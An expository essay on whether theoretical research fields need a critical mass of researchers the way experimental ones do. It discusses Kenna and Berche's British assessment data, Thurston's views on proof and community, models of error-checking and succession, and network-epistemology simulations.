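# Whether theoretical fields need critical mass as experimental fields do

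## What critical mass means, and what sets theory apart from experiment

In research, critical mass means the number of researchers below which output per person is markedly lower or the work is much less likely to survive. The term comes from nuclear physics, where it means the amount of fissile material needed to sustain a chain reaction. Discussions of critical mass in science usually contrast experimental fields, which are said to need a minimum of people and equipment before they produce much, with theory, which is said to need a good mind and time. Kenna and Berche (2010) start from this contrast in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, saying that life would be very hard for a single experimental physicist, while a pure mathematician may do quite well alone.

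*Does High-Quality Research Require "Critical Mass"?* (Harrison, 2009) describes how British funding decisions in the early 2000s increasingly favoured Oxford, Cambridge and London on the ground that world-class research requires critical mass. Harrison had met the argument before, in a study of Soviet aircraft-engine research in the 1930s and 1940s. Officials there spread money over many designers, grew impatient with the cost, concentrated the money on a few large projects, found that they had created monopolies, and began spreading it again. Harrison treated the existence and size of critical mass as factual questions whose answers no doubt differ between art history and particle accelerators, and did not claim to know the answers. *Beware the red herring in pursuit of excellence* (Wellings, 2003) complains that the British debate conflated several ideas about scale.

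### Thresholds and their look-alikes

A threshold is harder to establish than three other claims that are often mistaken for it. The first is that large fields produce more, as thirty people write more papers than three. The second is that returns rise steadily, so that every newcomer makes everyone else slightly more productive and no particular size matters. The third is saturation, where growth helps up to some size and then stops helping.

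The table gives invented figures for all four patterns, showing total output followed by output per person in brackets. Under steadily rising returns, each researcher produces 1 unit plus 0.1 for every colleague. Under saturation, the same rule holds up to ten people, after which output per person stays level. Under critical mass, each researcher produces 0.2 units in a group of fewer than eight people and 1 unit in a group of eight or more.

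| Pattern | 1 researcher | 3 researchers | 10 researchers | 30 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people, more output | 1 (1.0) | 3 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 30 (1.0) |
| Steadily rising returns | 1 (1.0) | 3.6 (1.2) | 19 (1.9) | 117 (3.9) |
| Saturation | 1 (1.0) | 3.6 (1.2) | 19 (1.9) | 57 (1.9) |
| Critical mass | 0.2 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.2) | 10 (1.0) | 30 (1.0) |

Total output rises from left to right in every row, so a rising total is no evidence of critical mass. Output per person is more informative, but it can also mislead, because critical mass and proportional growth look identical if only units of 10 and 30 are observed. Units below a true threshold tend to close, so a survey of existing units may well lack the small ones needed to tell the two patterns apart.

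British biology shows how larger research groups can produce more without any threshold. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, asked heads of laboratories how many people worked for them and counted the publications of 398 who replied. A straight line fits the counts about as well as anything more complex, with roughly 10 papers in five years for the head alone and 1.9 more for each further member. On that line, a laboratory of ten publishes about 27 papers and one of thirty about 65, while papers per person fall from 10 for a head working alone to just over 2 in a laboratory of thirty. Although biology is largely experimental, output does not drop sharply in the smallest laboratories. Paper counts are a crude measure, though, and a biologist with no staff still works in a department with other people's microscopes nearby.

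Saturation causes more confusion, because it does involve a special size. University Alliance's *new report shows size doesnt matter when it comes to research excellence* (2011) summarised results from the 2008 national assessment of British research: size and performance may go together among small units, with no further improvement above a certain point. A post on an LSE blog read this flattening as a possible sign of a "true" critical mass. But the flattening shows only where growth stops improving performance, not whether small units do badly enough to count as below a threshold. Kenna and Berche distinguish a lower critical mass, below which a group is vulnerable, from an upper critical mass, above which quality stops rising much. Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015), in *Academic research groups*, call the transition at the lower critical mass "barely noticeable" and reject the popular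 picture of a sudden jump in quality.

Equipment is the obvious source of a real threshold. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* (Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues, 2017) points to "lumpy" items such as costly machines and buildings. A unit cannot buy part of a scanner, so if it cannot afford a whole one, it does no scanning.

A threshold can also arise without equipment. In the 1970s the game theorist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter developed models in which each person joins an activity only if enough others do. Simon Fraser University's *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists attendance at faculty seminars among Schelling's examples. Suppose that ten colleagues will each come only if at least five others do. Attendance is then stable if all ten come or if nobody does. The seminar can survive the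 loss of four people, but if a fifth leaves, each of the remaining five can count on only four others, and nobody comes. This is critical mass in the strict sense, and it can apply to theorists' seminars as well.

### Team, group and field

A claim about critical mass can concern a team (the coauthors of one work), a group (the colleagues in one department or organisation) or a field (everyone working on the subject anywhere). Researchers use these words loosely. Berche and colleagues use "group" for the researchers in one discipline at one university, and they warn that this fits Britain or France better than Germany, where groups form around individual senior professors. Cook and colleagues use it for a single laboratory.

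A finding about whole universities or institutes need not hold for single laboratories or projects. Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues reviewed 60 studies. Those of universities or institutes pointed to economies of scale more often than to diseconomies or constant returns. Fewer studies looked at laboratories or projects, and their results were mixed.

The sole author of a paper may still depend on a large field for the problem, the techniques and the readers. It is also hard to say who works alone, as figures in *Research collaboration in groups and networks* illustrate. Among members of research groups who worked largely by themselves, those in the humanities averaged 4.6 publication points and those in natural science 0.8, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for all group members. Working alone appears to go with lower output in natural science but not in the humanities, though only 174 people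 across all subjects worked this way, and every one of them belonged to a group. Social Science Space's *Academic Funding* (2011) argued that researchers can attain critical mass through networks, without physical concentration.

Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, traced co-authorship in nine fields and found something like a threshold for whole fields. In a young field, authors form scattered clusters. Links between co-authors then grow faster than the number of authors, until the clusters join into one network that includes nearly everyone. This happened at 61 authors in research on scrapie and prions, 114 in cosmological inflation, 157 in carbon nanotubes and 915 in string theory. In earlier work, they had found only one field, cold fusion, where links grew in proportion to authors instead of faster.

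Those sizes are not consistently lower for theory than for experiment. They also do not show that researchers worked less well before the clusters joined. Bettencourt and Kaiser think that a distinct field emerges only once researchers share questions, concepts and methods. If so, the number of authors may matter less than their agreement on how to work. Co-authorship may also be a poor measure of contact among theorists. In most of the databases that *Who is the best connected scientist?* examined, the largest connected network included 80 to 90 per cent of authors. The share was smaller in high-energy theory, where researchers may talk a great deal without publishing together.

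Fields may also grow too large. In 2021 Chu and Evans published an analysis of 90 million papers. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades* summarizes them as arguing that progress does not keep pace with research investment and that established work becomes harder to challenge. *Below the Surface* (2026) explains their mechanism, in which a newcomer has to get through a vast literature to reach the frontier and citations flow back to the entrenched classics. Whether or not they are right, a field can publish more every year without having crossed any important threshold.

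### Having an idea, checking it, passing it on

The number of people a theoretical field needs may depend on the goal. Having a new idea, finding out whether it is right, and getting others to take it up and continue it may each have its own threshold.

The person who helps a theorist come up with ideas is someone who understands the work well enough to discuss it while it is still in progress. One such person may be enough, and some theorists seem to manage with none.

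Checking requires a critic, someone able and willing to find errors in finished or nearly finished work. A good interlocutor can be a bad critic, having come to share the assumptions that need attacking. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston writes that mathematicians are usually poor at verifying formal correctness but good at detecting weak points in an argument. As a graduate student, he learned that some published theorems were generally known to be false. People in the field could pass on that warning, but someone working alone from the journals could easily have missed it.

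Uptake of a result depends on a shared formalism, meaning definitions and notation that let researchers build on or refute one another's work. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes that took an hour with analysts, while for other parts the reverse was true. Earlier, as a young mathematician, Thurston had proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, a subject in geometry. The theorems were new and correct, but within a couple of years people were leaving the field, and it emptied. Graduate students heard that Thurston was "cleaning it out". Thurston denies that the subject was exhausted, and blames papers that assumed a background few readers had, along with the lack of credit left for anyone else. With a later subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, Thurston concentrated on teaching a way of thinking, through notes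 that went out to about 1,200 people, and the work flourished. This account relies on Thurston's memory of his own career.

### Kinds of theory

"Theoretical" covers pure mathematics, theoretical physics, philosophy, and work on concepts that no one can yet state formally. None of these requires apparatus, but they differ in how a theorist discovers a mistake.

A pure mathematician can offer a proof, which any competent reader can in principle check. How much of the subject is written down varies, though. Thurston thought that the documents in some algebraic areas come close to capturing the working knowledge, while in geometry much of it stays in people's heads. A theoretical physicist also has mathematics but eventually needs an experiment, and may wait years for an accelerator that other people run. Philosophers mostly have neither proof nor experiment to settle a dispute, so they rely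 heavily on one another's objections to test their ideas. Pre-formal work is even harder to test, because a theorem can be correct and still concern the wrong concept, which checking the algebra will not reveal.

Fields should therefore need critics more when they can rely less on proof and experiment. Kenna and Berche's estimates fit this loosely, with a lower critical mass of at most 2 for pure mathematics and 9.5 for philosophy and theology. If critical mass depended only on equipment, the figure for philosophy should be close to that for pure mathematics.

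### The two positions

Einstein advocated solitary work for theorists in *Science and Civilisation*, a 1933 speech at the Royal Albert Hall in London. He suggested filling posts in lighthouses and lightships with young people who wish to think about scientific problems, especially mathematical or philosophical ones (reproduced in UBC's *Albert Einstein*). One argument for this is that a new concept has to form in one mind, and discussing it early tends to pull it back towards familiar concepts. Colleagues also take up time and spread fashions. Thurston, who does not favour solitude, concedes that mathematicians follow fads and that this is probably an inefficient way to produce theorems. Experimenters have to accept these drawbacks. Kenna suggested to Times Higher Education that physics has a larger critical mass than mathematics because its experiments often require many people to work together.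 Theorists don't have to work in groups, so on this argument the critical mass for theory is one person.

Those who think theory needs a community can grant that ideas occur to individuals, but they deny that individuals reach them alone. Thurston argues that people who see how to prove a theorem rely on understanding they gained from other mathematicians, much as a footballer scores from a position the rest of the team created. Others then find the flaws and extend the result. Thurston adds that even if one person could prove every theorem in a group's path, the theorems "are wasted if nobody else learns them". On this view, a theorist needs colleagues as much as an experimenter does, but the need is easier to overlook because theory does not require expensive machinery.

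Much of this disagreement disappears once it is clear whether "critical mass" refers to a group or a field. A lighthouse keeper with a library and a postal service has a field but no group. People still disagree about whether conversation improves ideas while they are forming, and whether it takes two or three able correspondents or a hundred for ideas to be checked and taken up.

### Two fields of AI safety

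Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are. One question is how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. The very few people who work in the field hope to use the answers to align very capable AI, so that it pursues what people intend.

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of trained neural networks by examining their internal workings. One question is which parts a language model uses to add two numbers. Researchers answer it by running the model many times and altering its parts to see what changes. They need computing power and access to models for this, but they also have to decide what would count as an explanation.

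## Models of why the number of researchers should matter

Colleagues may help a researcher by sharing the cost of an instrument, finding mistakes, training successors or passing on results. Each kind of help implies a different relation between the number of researchers and what they achieve, and simple models show these differences clearly. Modellers have to invent most of the parameters, so the shape of a curve is more reliable than any single value on it.

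### Shared fixed costs

Suppose a laboratory needs six people working full time to keep its instrument running, and each additional person produces one unit of results a year. This creates a true threshold, because a laboratory of six or fewer produces no results however hard its members work. Above the threshold, annual output per person rises with size, from 0.25 units in a laboratory of eight to 0.5 in one of twelve and 0.9 in one of sixty.

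A group needs a minimum size only because its instrument requires continuing work. If the instrument took six person-years to build and then ran by itself, one researcher could build it in six years, so being small would delay a group's results but not prevent them. A group that can rent time on someone else's instrument doesn't need a minimum size either, but the field still does, because enough people must want to use the instrument to keep it running.

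Theorists have little overhead of this kind. If maintaining a library and some computers takes a tenth of one person's time, output per person is 0.9 units for somebody working alone and 0.99 in a group of ten. Some theories require years of work on definitions before anyone can prove a theorem with them, but that work has to happen only once, and one person can do it slowly.

### The cost of learning

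A theorist's main requirement before starting research is education, and colleagues cannot do the learning for them. Jones (2009), in *The burden of knowledge and the ‘death of the Renaissance man’*, argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, so people study for longer, master a narrower area and rely more on collaborators. On this account, the growing burden of knowledge lengthens doctorates, enlarges teams and makes innovation harder. The argument does not depend on equipment, so it should apply to theorists too.

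If a career lasts 30 years and each specialty takes four years to master, a lone researcher whose problem draws on two specialties must study for eight years and has 22 left for research. A problem that draws on five leaves only 10, whereas five specialists who master one each have 26 years apiece, less the time they spend explaining things to one another. One person cannot solve a problem that draws on eight specialties, because the studying would take 32 years, but two people who learn four each would still have 14 years left. The burden of knowledge therefore produces a threshold in theoretical fields that rises as the frontier advances, but it is a threshold for the size of a team, which is two people for the eight-specialty problem.

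The forum post *Against the burden of knowledge* objects that new discoveries often replace what people had to learn before, so education need not get longer and may get shorter. If a better theory merged the eight specialties into four, the problem would again fit into one career. The post also disputes that specialisation mostly takes the form of larger academic teams.

Recent data partly fit Jones's argument. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, sampled 47,959 articles from six fields. Teams grew by an estimated 37 per cent between 2010 and 2022, while articles came to cover a narrower range of topics. Teams grew even in the arts and humanities, where equipment is unlikely to be the reason. But Jones's argument also implies that individuals should become narrower, and established researchers' range of topics stayed about the same or widened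 slightly. The figures do not separate theorists from experimenters. The sudden arrival of Soviet mathematics in the West gives economists a more direct test.

### Finding errors

Suppose a finished argument contains one flaw, and each critic who reads it has an independent 30 per cent chance of catching the flaw. The probability that *n* critics all miss the flaw is 0.7 to the power *n*, which is 0.7 for one critic, 0.49 for two, 0.17 for five and 0.03 for ten. The first critic lowers this probability by 30 percentage points and the tenth by about one. In this model, each additional critic helps less than the one before, and there is no threshold.

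A theory that depends on long chains of reasoning comes closer to needing a minimum number of critics. If an argument has 20 steps and its author gets each one right with probability 0.95, the whole argument is right only 36 per cent of the time. Suppose that critics look for flaws in every step, and that the author can repair whatever they find without making new mistakes. One critic then raises the chance that everything is right to 49 per cent, and five raise it to 84 per cent. With 100 steps, the unaided author succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, and the first critic adds only two percentage points, while the fifth adds 13. Even so, the chance of success does not jump at a particular number of critics, but rises faster with each of the first few.

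These figures assume that critics miss flaws independently, which is optimistic for people who trained together. Suppose that one flaw in five lies in an assumption shared by a whole school of researchers, and that no member can see these flaws. Each member independently catches any other flaw with probability 0.375. Each still catches 30 per cent of flaws overall, so testing members one at a time would not reveal the shared blind spot. Yet a flaw now survives ten of them with probability 0.21 instead of 0.03, and adding more members cannot bring this below 0.20.

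| Number of critics | One flaw survives, independent critics | One flaw survives, critics with a shared blind spot | 20-step argument wholly right, independent critics | 100-step argument wholly right, independent critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

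An eleventh member of the school would lower the 0.21 probability that a flaw goes uncaught by about 0.3 percentage points. An outsider with an ordinary 30 per cent chance of catching any flaw would lower it by about 6 points. In a small field whose members all learned from the same few people, where the next critic trained may matter more than how many critics there already are.

Critics can also lose their independence by listening to one another. The philosopher Zollman (2025) explains this in *Beliefs and Social Networks* with a bag of red and blue marbles. People privately draw three marbles each, then announce in turn which colour they think is more common in the bag. If the first person says red, someone who drew two blues and a red has reason to say red too, because the first person must have drawn at least two reds. Later announcements carry very little information, because people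 would now say red after most draws. The group can settle on the wrong colour even when all the draws combined point to the right one. Laboratory experiments largely confirm that groups waste information in this way, though some subjects ignore the others and trust their own draw, which helps everyone after them. Similarly, a tenth colleague may check a proof less carefully if nine others have already approved it.

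Experimenters need critics too, but experiments can partly replace them. An experiment that would expose a flaw with probability 0.8 does slightly better than four independent critics, who together would catch it with probability 0.76. A theorist with no experiment to run needs all four critics to have a similar chance of finding the flaw.

### Keeping a line of work alive

Somebody has to carry on the work when its founder stops. Mathematicians model this kind of survival with a branching process, in which each person has a random number of successors, who have successors of their own, and so on. Suppose that researchers train 1.5 successors on average and that the number follows a Poisson distribution, a standard way to describe counts of chance events. A founder then trains nobody with probability *e*^(−1.5), or 0.22. The probability *q* that the line dies out sooner or later is higher,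 because successors can fail to find successors. A line dies out exactly when the lines of all the founder's successors die out, which for a Poisson distribution means that

*q* = *e*^(1.5(*q* − 1)).

The probability that a lone founder's line of work dies out is about 0.42, even though researchers on average more than replace themselves. In over half of these cases, the line ends because the founder trains nobody. If several people begin separate lines, the probability that all of them die out is 0.17 for two founders, 0.07 for three and 0.013 for five.

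Survival in this model is markedly less likely below a handful of people, so theory has a critical mass in that sense. The risk of extinction falls smoothly as the number of founders rises, so the exact critical mass depends on how much risk one accepts. It also depends heavily on the average number of successors per person. At an average of 1.1, the lines of five founders all die out with probability 0.38, and it takes 23 founders to reduce the risk to the level for five founders at an average of 1.5. At an average of one or fewer, every line eventually dies out, however many founders there are. This sharp threshold applies to successors per person rather than the number of people. It is the same threshold as in nuclear physics, where a chain reaction continues only if each fission sets off at least one more on average.

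The size of a field can affect how many successors each member trains, because students may avoid a subject with few jobs and few people to talk to. If members of a field with fewer than ten people train 0.9 successors each, while members of larger fields train 1.5, then a field of eight tends to shrink and a field of twelve tends to grow, which makes ten a threshold in the strict sense.

The spread of ideas can have a similar threshold. Zollman describes models of "complex contagion", in which people adopt an idea only after hearing it from several others. If they must hear it from at least two people, a lone theorist can explain a new formalism to everyone in the field without persuading anyone, while two theorists can persuade every colleague they share. Some evidence suggests that ideas spread this way on social media, although researchers disagree about it. Complex contagion seems at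 least as plausible for a difficult formalism, which takes months to learn and is of little use to someone whose colleagues do not know it.

A branching process leaves out two features of real research, one that lowers the risk of losing a theory and one that raises it. The first is that a theory can survive in print after its last researcher, and a reader may revive it decades later, though only as far as the papers contain what a reader needs. The second is that separate lines often depend on the same funder or the same fashion. If an event that ends all five lines at once has a 10 per cent chance of happening, the risk of losing everything rises from 0.013 to 0.11, and recruiting more founders under the same funder cannot bring it below 0.10.

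### Whether more communication is better

Kenna and Berche base their model of research groups on contacts between pairs of people. The number of possible pairs grows faster than the group, from six among four people to 45 among ten. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, showed that contact can also do harm.

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers choose between a familiar treatment and a new one that is better. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each works on the treatment that looks best to them, so only two test the new one. Both get a mildly disappointing result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The chance that both get such a result is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. After the four share these results, even the most optimistic researcher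 puts the probability at only 0.46. All four then work on the familiar treatment, which gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other disappointing result, her estimate would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another test.

Zollman then simulated whole communities, 10,000 times for each arrangement, using a model by the economists Bala and Goyal. When researchers sat in a ring and heard only from their two neighbours, the community settled on the better option more often than when everyone heard from everyone, but took much longer. Among all possible networks of up to six people, sparse networks were likewise more accurate but slower than dense ones. An unlucky run of results reaches fewer researchers in a sparse network, so somebody usually keeps testing the unpopular option. Because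 researchers who hear different results disagree about which option is better, the community doesn't need anyone to work on an idea they think is wrong.

Zollman's result became an influential argument for limiting communication between researchers, but it depends on a narrow set of conditions. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran his simulations with other parameters. Zollman had given the two options success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, which are very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers, the advantage of the ring fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded at a rate of 0.51, and it vanished at 0.525. It also shrank with more data per round or more researchers. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better option in 100 per cent of runs and the fully connected community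 in 99.12 per cent, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected community.

In these simulations, the effect of community size is more relevant to critical mass than the effect of links between researchers. A larger community gathers more data in each round, so a run of bad luck rarely misleads everyone. Accuracy rises with size and levels off near certainty, so the simulations show saturation but no threshold.

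Zollman now says that a diversity of approaches helps only when problems are hard, and that many ways of preserving it delay consensus. In several laboratory experiments, groups searching for good solutions sometimes performed better with limited information. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* includes sparse networks, individual inertia and noisy communication among the ways to preserve alternatives temporarily. Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have researchers be stubborn or apply stricter standards of evidence than ignore good data.

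A small theoretical field seems to fall inside the narrow range where isolation might help, because it has few members, little feedback and rival approaches that are hard to rank. But it is doubtful that the model fits theory at all. The simulated researchers learn from repeated trials with random outcomes, and they take every result they receive at face value. Theorists mostly exchange arguments, and a theorist who receives a bad one may find the mistake. Zollman reports that when Borg and colleagues simulated researchers who exchange arguments, the value of communication depended partly on the researchers' willingness to share criticism of their own positions.

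Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology*, dispute a historical example of communication harming research. In the example, which Zollman used in 2010, researchers gave up the correct hypothesis that bacteria commonly cause stomach ulcers because of one influential study from 1954. The gastroenterologist Palmer had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria. Radomski and colleagues searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, so there was hardly any research for Palmer to discourage. The three also point out that a widely read error reaches more potential critics. Palmer had used a stain that does not reveal these bacteria, and an earlier paper that Palmer cited had warned about it. They doubt that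 a better historical example would be easy to find.

The effect of communication also depends on what people pass on. Assaad, in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, simulated groups of ten who gathered evidence about a true hypothesis for 100 rounds. In parallel versions of each run, the members shared their evidence, averaged their degrees of belief, told one another only "yes" or "no", or kept silent. Sharing evidence worked best when everyone interpreted it correctly. When members misread weak evidence in different directions, averaging worked best because their errors partly cancelled out. Bare yes-or-no reports often drove the whole group to a false consensus, even where silent members would have reached the truth on their own. Among theorists, a full argument that colleagues can check is the closest equivalent to shared evidence, while news that a respected colleague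 finds an approach promising is closer to a bare "yes".

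## Assessments of university research groups by size

Every few years since 1986, panels of academics have graded research at British universities, and the government has distributed money according to the grades. The 2008 round, called the Research Assessment Exercise, covered 67 subjects. Universities chose which staff to enter, and each full-time researcher submitted up to four pieces of work. The panels sorted the work into five levels, from world-leading (four stars) down to unclassified, and also graded each group's research environment and its members' honours. Kenna and Berche used the results to estimate their lower and upper critical masses. They counted the staff a university entered in one subject as a group.

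They measured quality with the formula that decided English research funding in 2009. If *p*₄, *p*₃ and *p*₂ are the percentages of a group's work with four, three and two stars, its quality is

*s* = *p*₄ + (3/7)*p*₃ + (1/7)*p*₂.

A group with 20 per cent of its work rated four stars, 40 per cent three and 30 per cent two scores about 41 out of 100. The funders gave four-star work more weight in 2010, but this hardly changed the estimates.

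Some panels were probably stricter than others. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Normalization of peer-evaluation measures of group research quality across academic disciplines*, calculated that large computer science groups averaged 57.5 and large biology groups only 37.1, although British biology ranks high internationally. It is therefore safer to look at how quality changes with size within a subject than to compare scores between subjects.

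### From pairs of colleagues to a broken line

Kenna and Berche (2010), in *The extensive nature of group quality*, built their model from individuals and pairs. In a group of *N* people, each member contributes a strength *a* on average, which reflects ability but also teaching load, library access and the prestige of the university. Each pair of colleagues contributes a further *b* by working or talking together. As there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, the strength of the whole group is

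*S* = *aN* + *bN*(*N* − 1)/2.

Quality is strength per head, so

*s* = *a* + *b*(*N* − 1)/2.

Each new member therefore raises the quality of the group by *b*/2, so a graph of quality against size is a straight line. The line cannot continue for ever, because nobody can keep up useful contact with 80 colleagues. In the model, a group above a certain size, called the breakpoint or upper critical mass, splits into subgroups. Each new member then brings fewer useful contacts, and quality follows a second, flatter line.

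*Statistics of statisticians* (Kenna and Berche, 2011) gives fitted lines for the quality of applied mathematics groups, roughly 5 + 2.5*N* for groups of *N* people up to about 12 or 13, and 32 + 0.4*N* above that. The expected score is 17.5 for a group of five, 30 for ten, 40 for twenty and 48 for forty. According to the model, a lone applied mathematician would score 7.5, and the other 22.5 points in a group of ten come from interaction. Differences in size account for about three quarters of the variation in scores among applied mathematics groups, and for about half in physics and in philosophy and theology.

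### Where the lower critical mass comes from

The lower critical mass is half the breakpoint. Kenna and Berche derived it by asking where a new researcher would add most to the total strength of a subject. In statistics and operational research (the mathematics of planning and logistics), for example, they put the quality of a group of *N* people at about 15 + 1.9*N* up to a breakpoint of roughly 18 people, and at about 51 above it.

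A newcomer to a large group adds 51 to its strength, because the group gains a person of the usual quality and nobody else's work improves. A newcomer to a small group also improves the work of everyone already there, but there are few people to benefit. Going from five people to six adds only 36, while going from twelve to thirteen adds 62. The gain reaches 51 when the group already has nine members, which is half the breakpoint. Below nine, the subject as a whole gains more if the newcomer joins a large group.

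Kenna and Berche describe groups below this size as vulnerable to extinction, but their calculation uses no data on which groups closed. They cite a study by Palla and colleagues of co-authorship in condensed matter physics, in which teams of more than about 20 people differed from smaller ones in how long they lasted. That figure is close to Kenna and Berche's upper value for physics, not their lower one. Berche and colleagues acknowledge that quality does not jump at the lower value either. On the fitted line, statistics groups of eight, nine and ten score 30, 32 and 34, so the lower critical mass is advice on where to put staff rather than a threshold.

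The advice also depends on quality staying level as groups grow past the breakpoint. In applied mathematics, quality keeps rising, so newcomers to a large group still improve the work of others. On the fitted lines, a newcomer adds more to an applied mathematics group of forty than to any group of fewer than ten, although the published lower critical mass is 6.2.

### Theory and experiment in the estimates

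The table shows the estimates for seven subjects, with margins of error for the lower values.

| Subject | Number of groups | Lower critical mass | Upper critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | at most 2 | at most 4 |
| Economics | 35 | 5.3 ± 1.4 | 10.7 |
| Applied mathematics | 45 | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 12.5 |
| Philosophy and theology | 80 | 9.5 ± 1.5 | 19.0 |
| Biology | 51 | 10.4 ± 1.6 | 20.8 |
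| Physics | 42 | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 25.3 |
| English | 87 | 15.9 ± 1.4 | 31.8 |

Applied mathematics and physics offer the closest comparison between theory and experiment, because many theoretical physicists entered the exercise under applied mathematics, while most of the staff entered under physics were experimenters. Physics World's *Why 13 and 25 are magic numbers for physicists* reported that the best group size is 13 for theorists and 25 for experimenters. These are the upper critical masses, and the lower ones are about 6 for theorists and 13 for experimenters.

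The quality of applied mathematics groups kept rising beyond 13 members, though more slowly, so calling 13 the best size for theorists is misleading. In physics, quality levelled off beyond 25, but that does not make 25 an optimum. Lancaster, with 26 physicists, had the highest quality score in 2008, while Cambridge had the largest group, with 141. Berche and colleagues suggest that the best groups just above the breakpoint communicate unusually well, but these may simply be the luckiest of many groups of about that size.

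The twofold difference between applied mathematics and physics fits the idea that experimenters need more colleagues, but the other fields in the table do not follow this pattern. Philosophy and theology are level with biology, within the margins of error, and English is above physics. Law is at 15.4, and business and management, at 23.8, is above medical sciences, at 20.4. These results would be unexpected if expensive equipment were the main reason for needing colleagues.

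The lower critical mass is high for philosophy, law and English, but only 3.2 for French, German, Dutch and Scandinavian languages. A greater need for critics might explain the high figures, but scholars of those languages should then need critics too. How universities organise subjects may matter as much as how people think in them. A language department can be small because few students choose the language, and its members may find their closest colleagues at other universities.

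The model's explanation of the breakpoint as the number of colleagues with whom one person can usefully communicate is also questionable here. It would mean that scholars of English can keep up with 32 colleagues, applied mathematicians with 13 and pure mathematicians with four. Jump (2012) reported in *Do too many researchers spoil the outcome?* that Kenna rejected the idea that pure mathematicians cannot communicate with more than four people. But if physics has a higher breakpoint because of its experiments, as Kenna suggested, then the breakpoint depends on how many colleagues the work requires, and the limits of communication explain little of the difference between subjects.

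### Pure mathematics

Kenna and Berche found no breakpoint in pure mathematics. A single straight line fitted the scores best, starting at 28.1 and rising by 0.5 for each additional member. This resembled the flatter line for large groups in applied mathematics, so they concluded that every pure mathematics group was already above the breakpoint. The smallest group had four members, so the breakpoint could be no higher than four, and the critical mass, which they define as half the breakpoint, no higher than two.

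The data are equally consistent with pure mathematics having no breakpoint and each additional colleague helping a little at every group size. The expected score rises from about 30 in a group of four to 43 in a group of thirty. This steady rise doesn't imply a critical mass of two or any other number. The data include no groups of fewer than four people, so they cannot show whether pure mathematicians do markedly worse alone.

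The assessments show that pure mathematicians depend less on group size than applied mathematicians do. A group of five has an expected score of about 31 in pure mathematics and 17.5 in applied mathematics. Assessors being stricter in one subject is unlikely to explain this gap, because large groups in the two subjects had nearly the same average score. Kenna and Berche point out that pure mathematicians usually publish alone or in pairs. Their most important colleagues may well work elsewhere, so a count of staff at one university leaves them out.

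### A sharp break or a gradual bend

If the true relation were a single straight line, a change of slope as large as the observed one would appear by chance less than 0.1 per cent of the time in applied mathematics, biology and philosophy. It would appear 9 per cent of the time in economics and about 20 per cent in chemistry and in statistics. By the usual 5 per cent standard, these last three subjects provide no good evidence of a breakpoint, even though the table gives a figure for economics. Engineering showed no clear pattern, and Kenna and Berche left it out.

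In computer science, three possible breakpoints, at 11, 33 and 49 people, fitted the scores about equally well. Berche and colleagues speculate that the subject combines formal and theoretical work with empirical work, each with its own pattern. If so, computer science could be a good field in which to compare theory with experiment, but the 2008 grades do not separate the two kinds of researcher.

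Even a convincing change of slope may be gradual, with no particular size at which it happens. In *Statistics of statisticians*, Kenna and Berche also fitted smooth curves. For applied mathematics, the broken line accounted for 74.2 per cent of the variation in scores and a logarithmic curve for 72.8 per cent. On a logarithmic curve, each new member helps less than the one before, and no size marks a boundary. For statistics, a smooth cubic curve did slightly better than the broken line. They prefer the broken line because it follows from a model of how people interact. They also know of no way to extract critical masses from the other curves, but that is not evidence that critical masses exist.

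The estimate for statistics also depends on leaving out one group, a joint entry by Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt universities. It was the largest, with 30 people, and scored only 31.4. Kenna and Berche reasonably argue that staff from two universities do not form a single cohesive group, but they removed the entry after noticing that the fitted line sloped downwards among the largest groups. Their paper lists every score, so readers can examine all 30 groups without fitting a line.

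| People in the group | Number of groups | Average quality | Lowest and highest quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 4 | 21 | 19 and 23 |
| 7 to just under 10 | 6 | 32 | 23 and 46 |
| 10 to 16 | 14 | 39 | 29 and 53 |
| More than 20 | 6 | 45 | 31 and 63 |

The largest difference is between the smallest groups and the next size up, and it looks the most like a threshold of all the comparisons here, at around six people. But only four groups had five or fewer people, and three of them were at former polytechnics (Greenwich, London Metropolitan and Plymouth), which became universities in 1992. These three may have scored poorly because their universities had less research money and a weaker research tradition. Nottingham, with nine statisticians, scored 46, higher than Southampton, which had 29 statisticians and scored 41.

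Kenna and Berche found that size and quality were related in much the same way in France, but the French evaluators graded larger units that could include several research teams. Because a threshold would appear in small groups, which these units hide, the French assessments cannot settle whether one exists.

### Whether good groups grow

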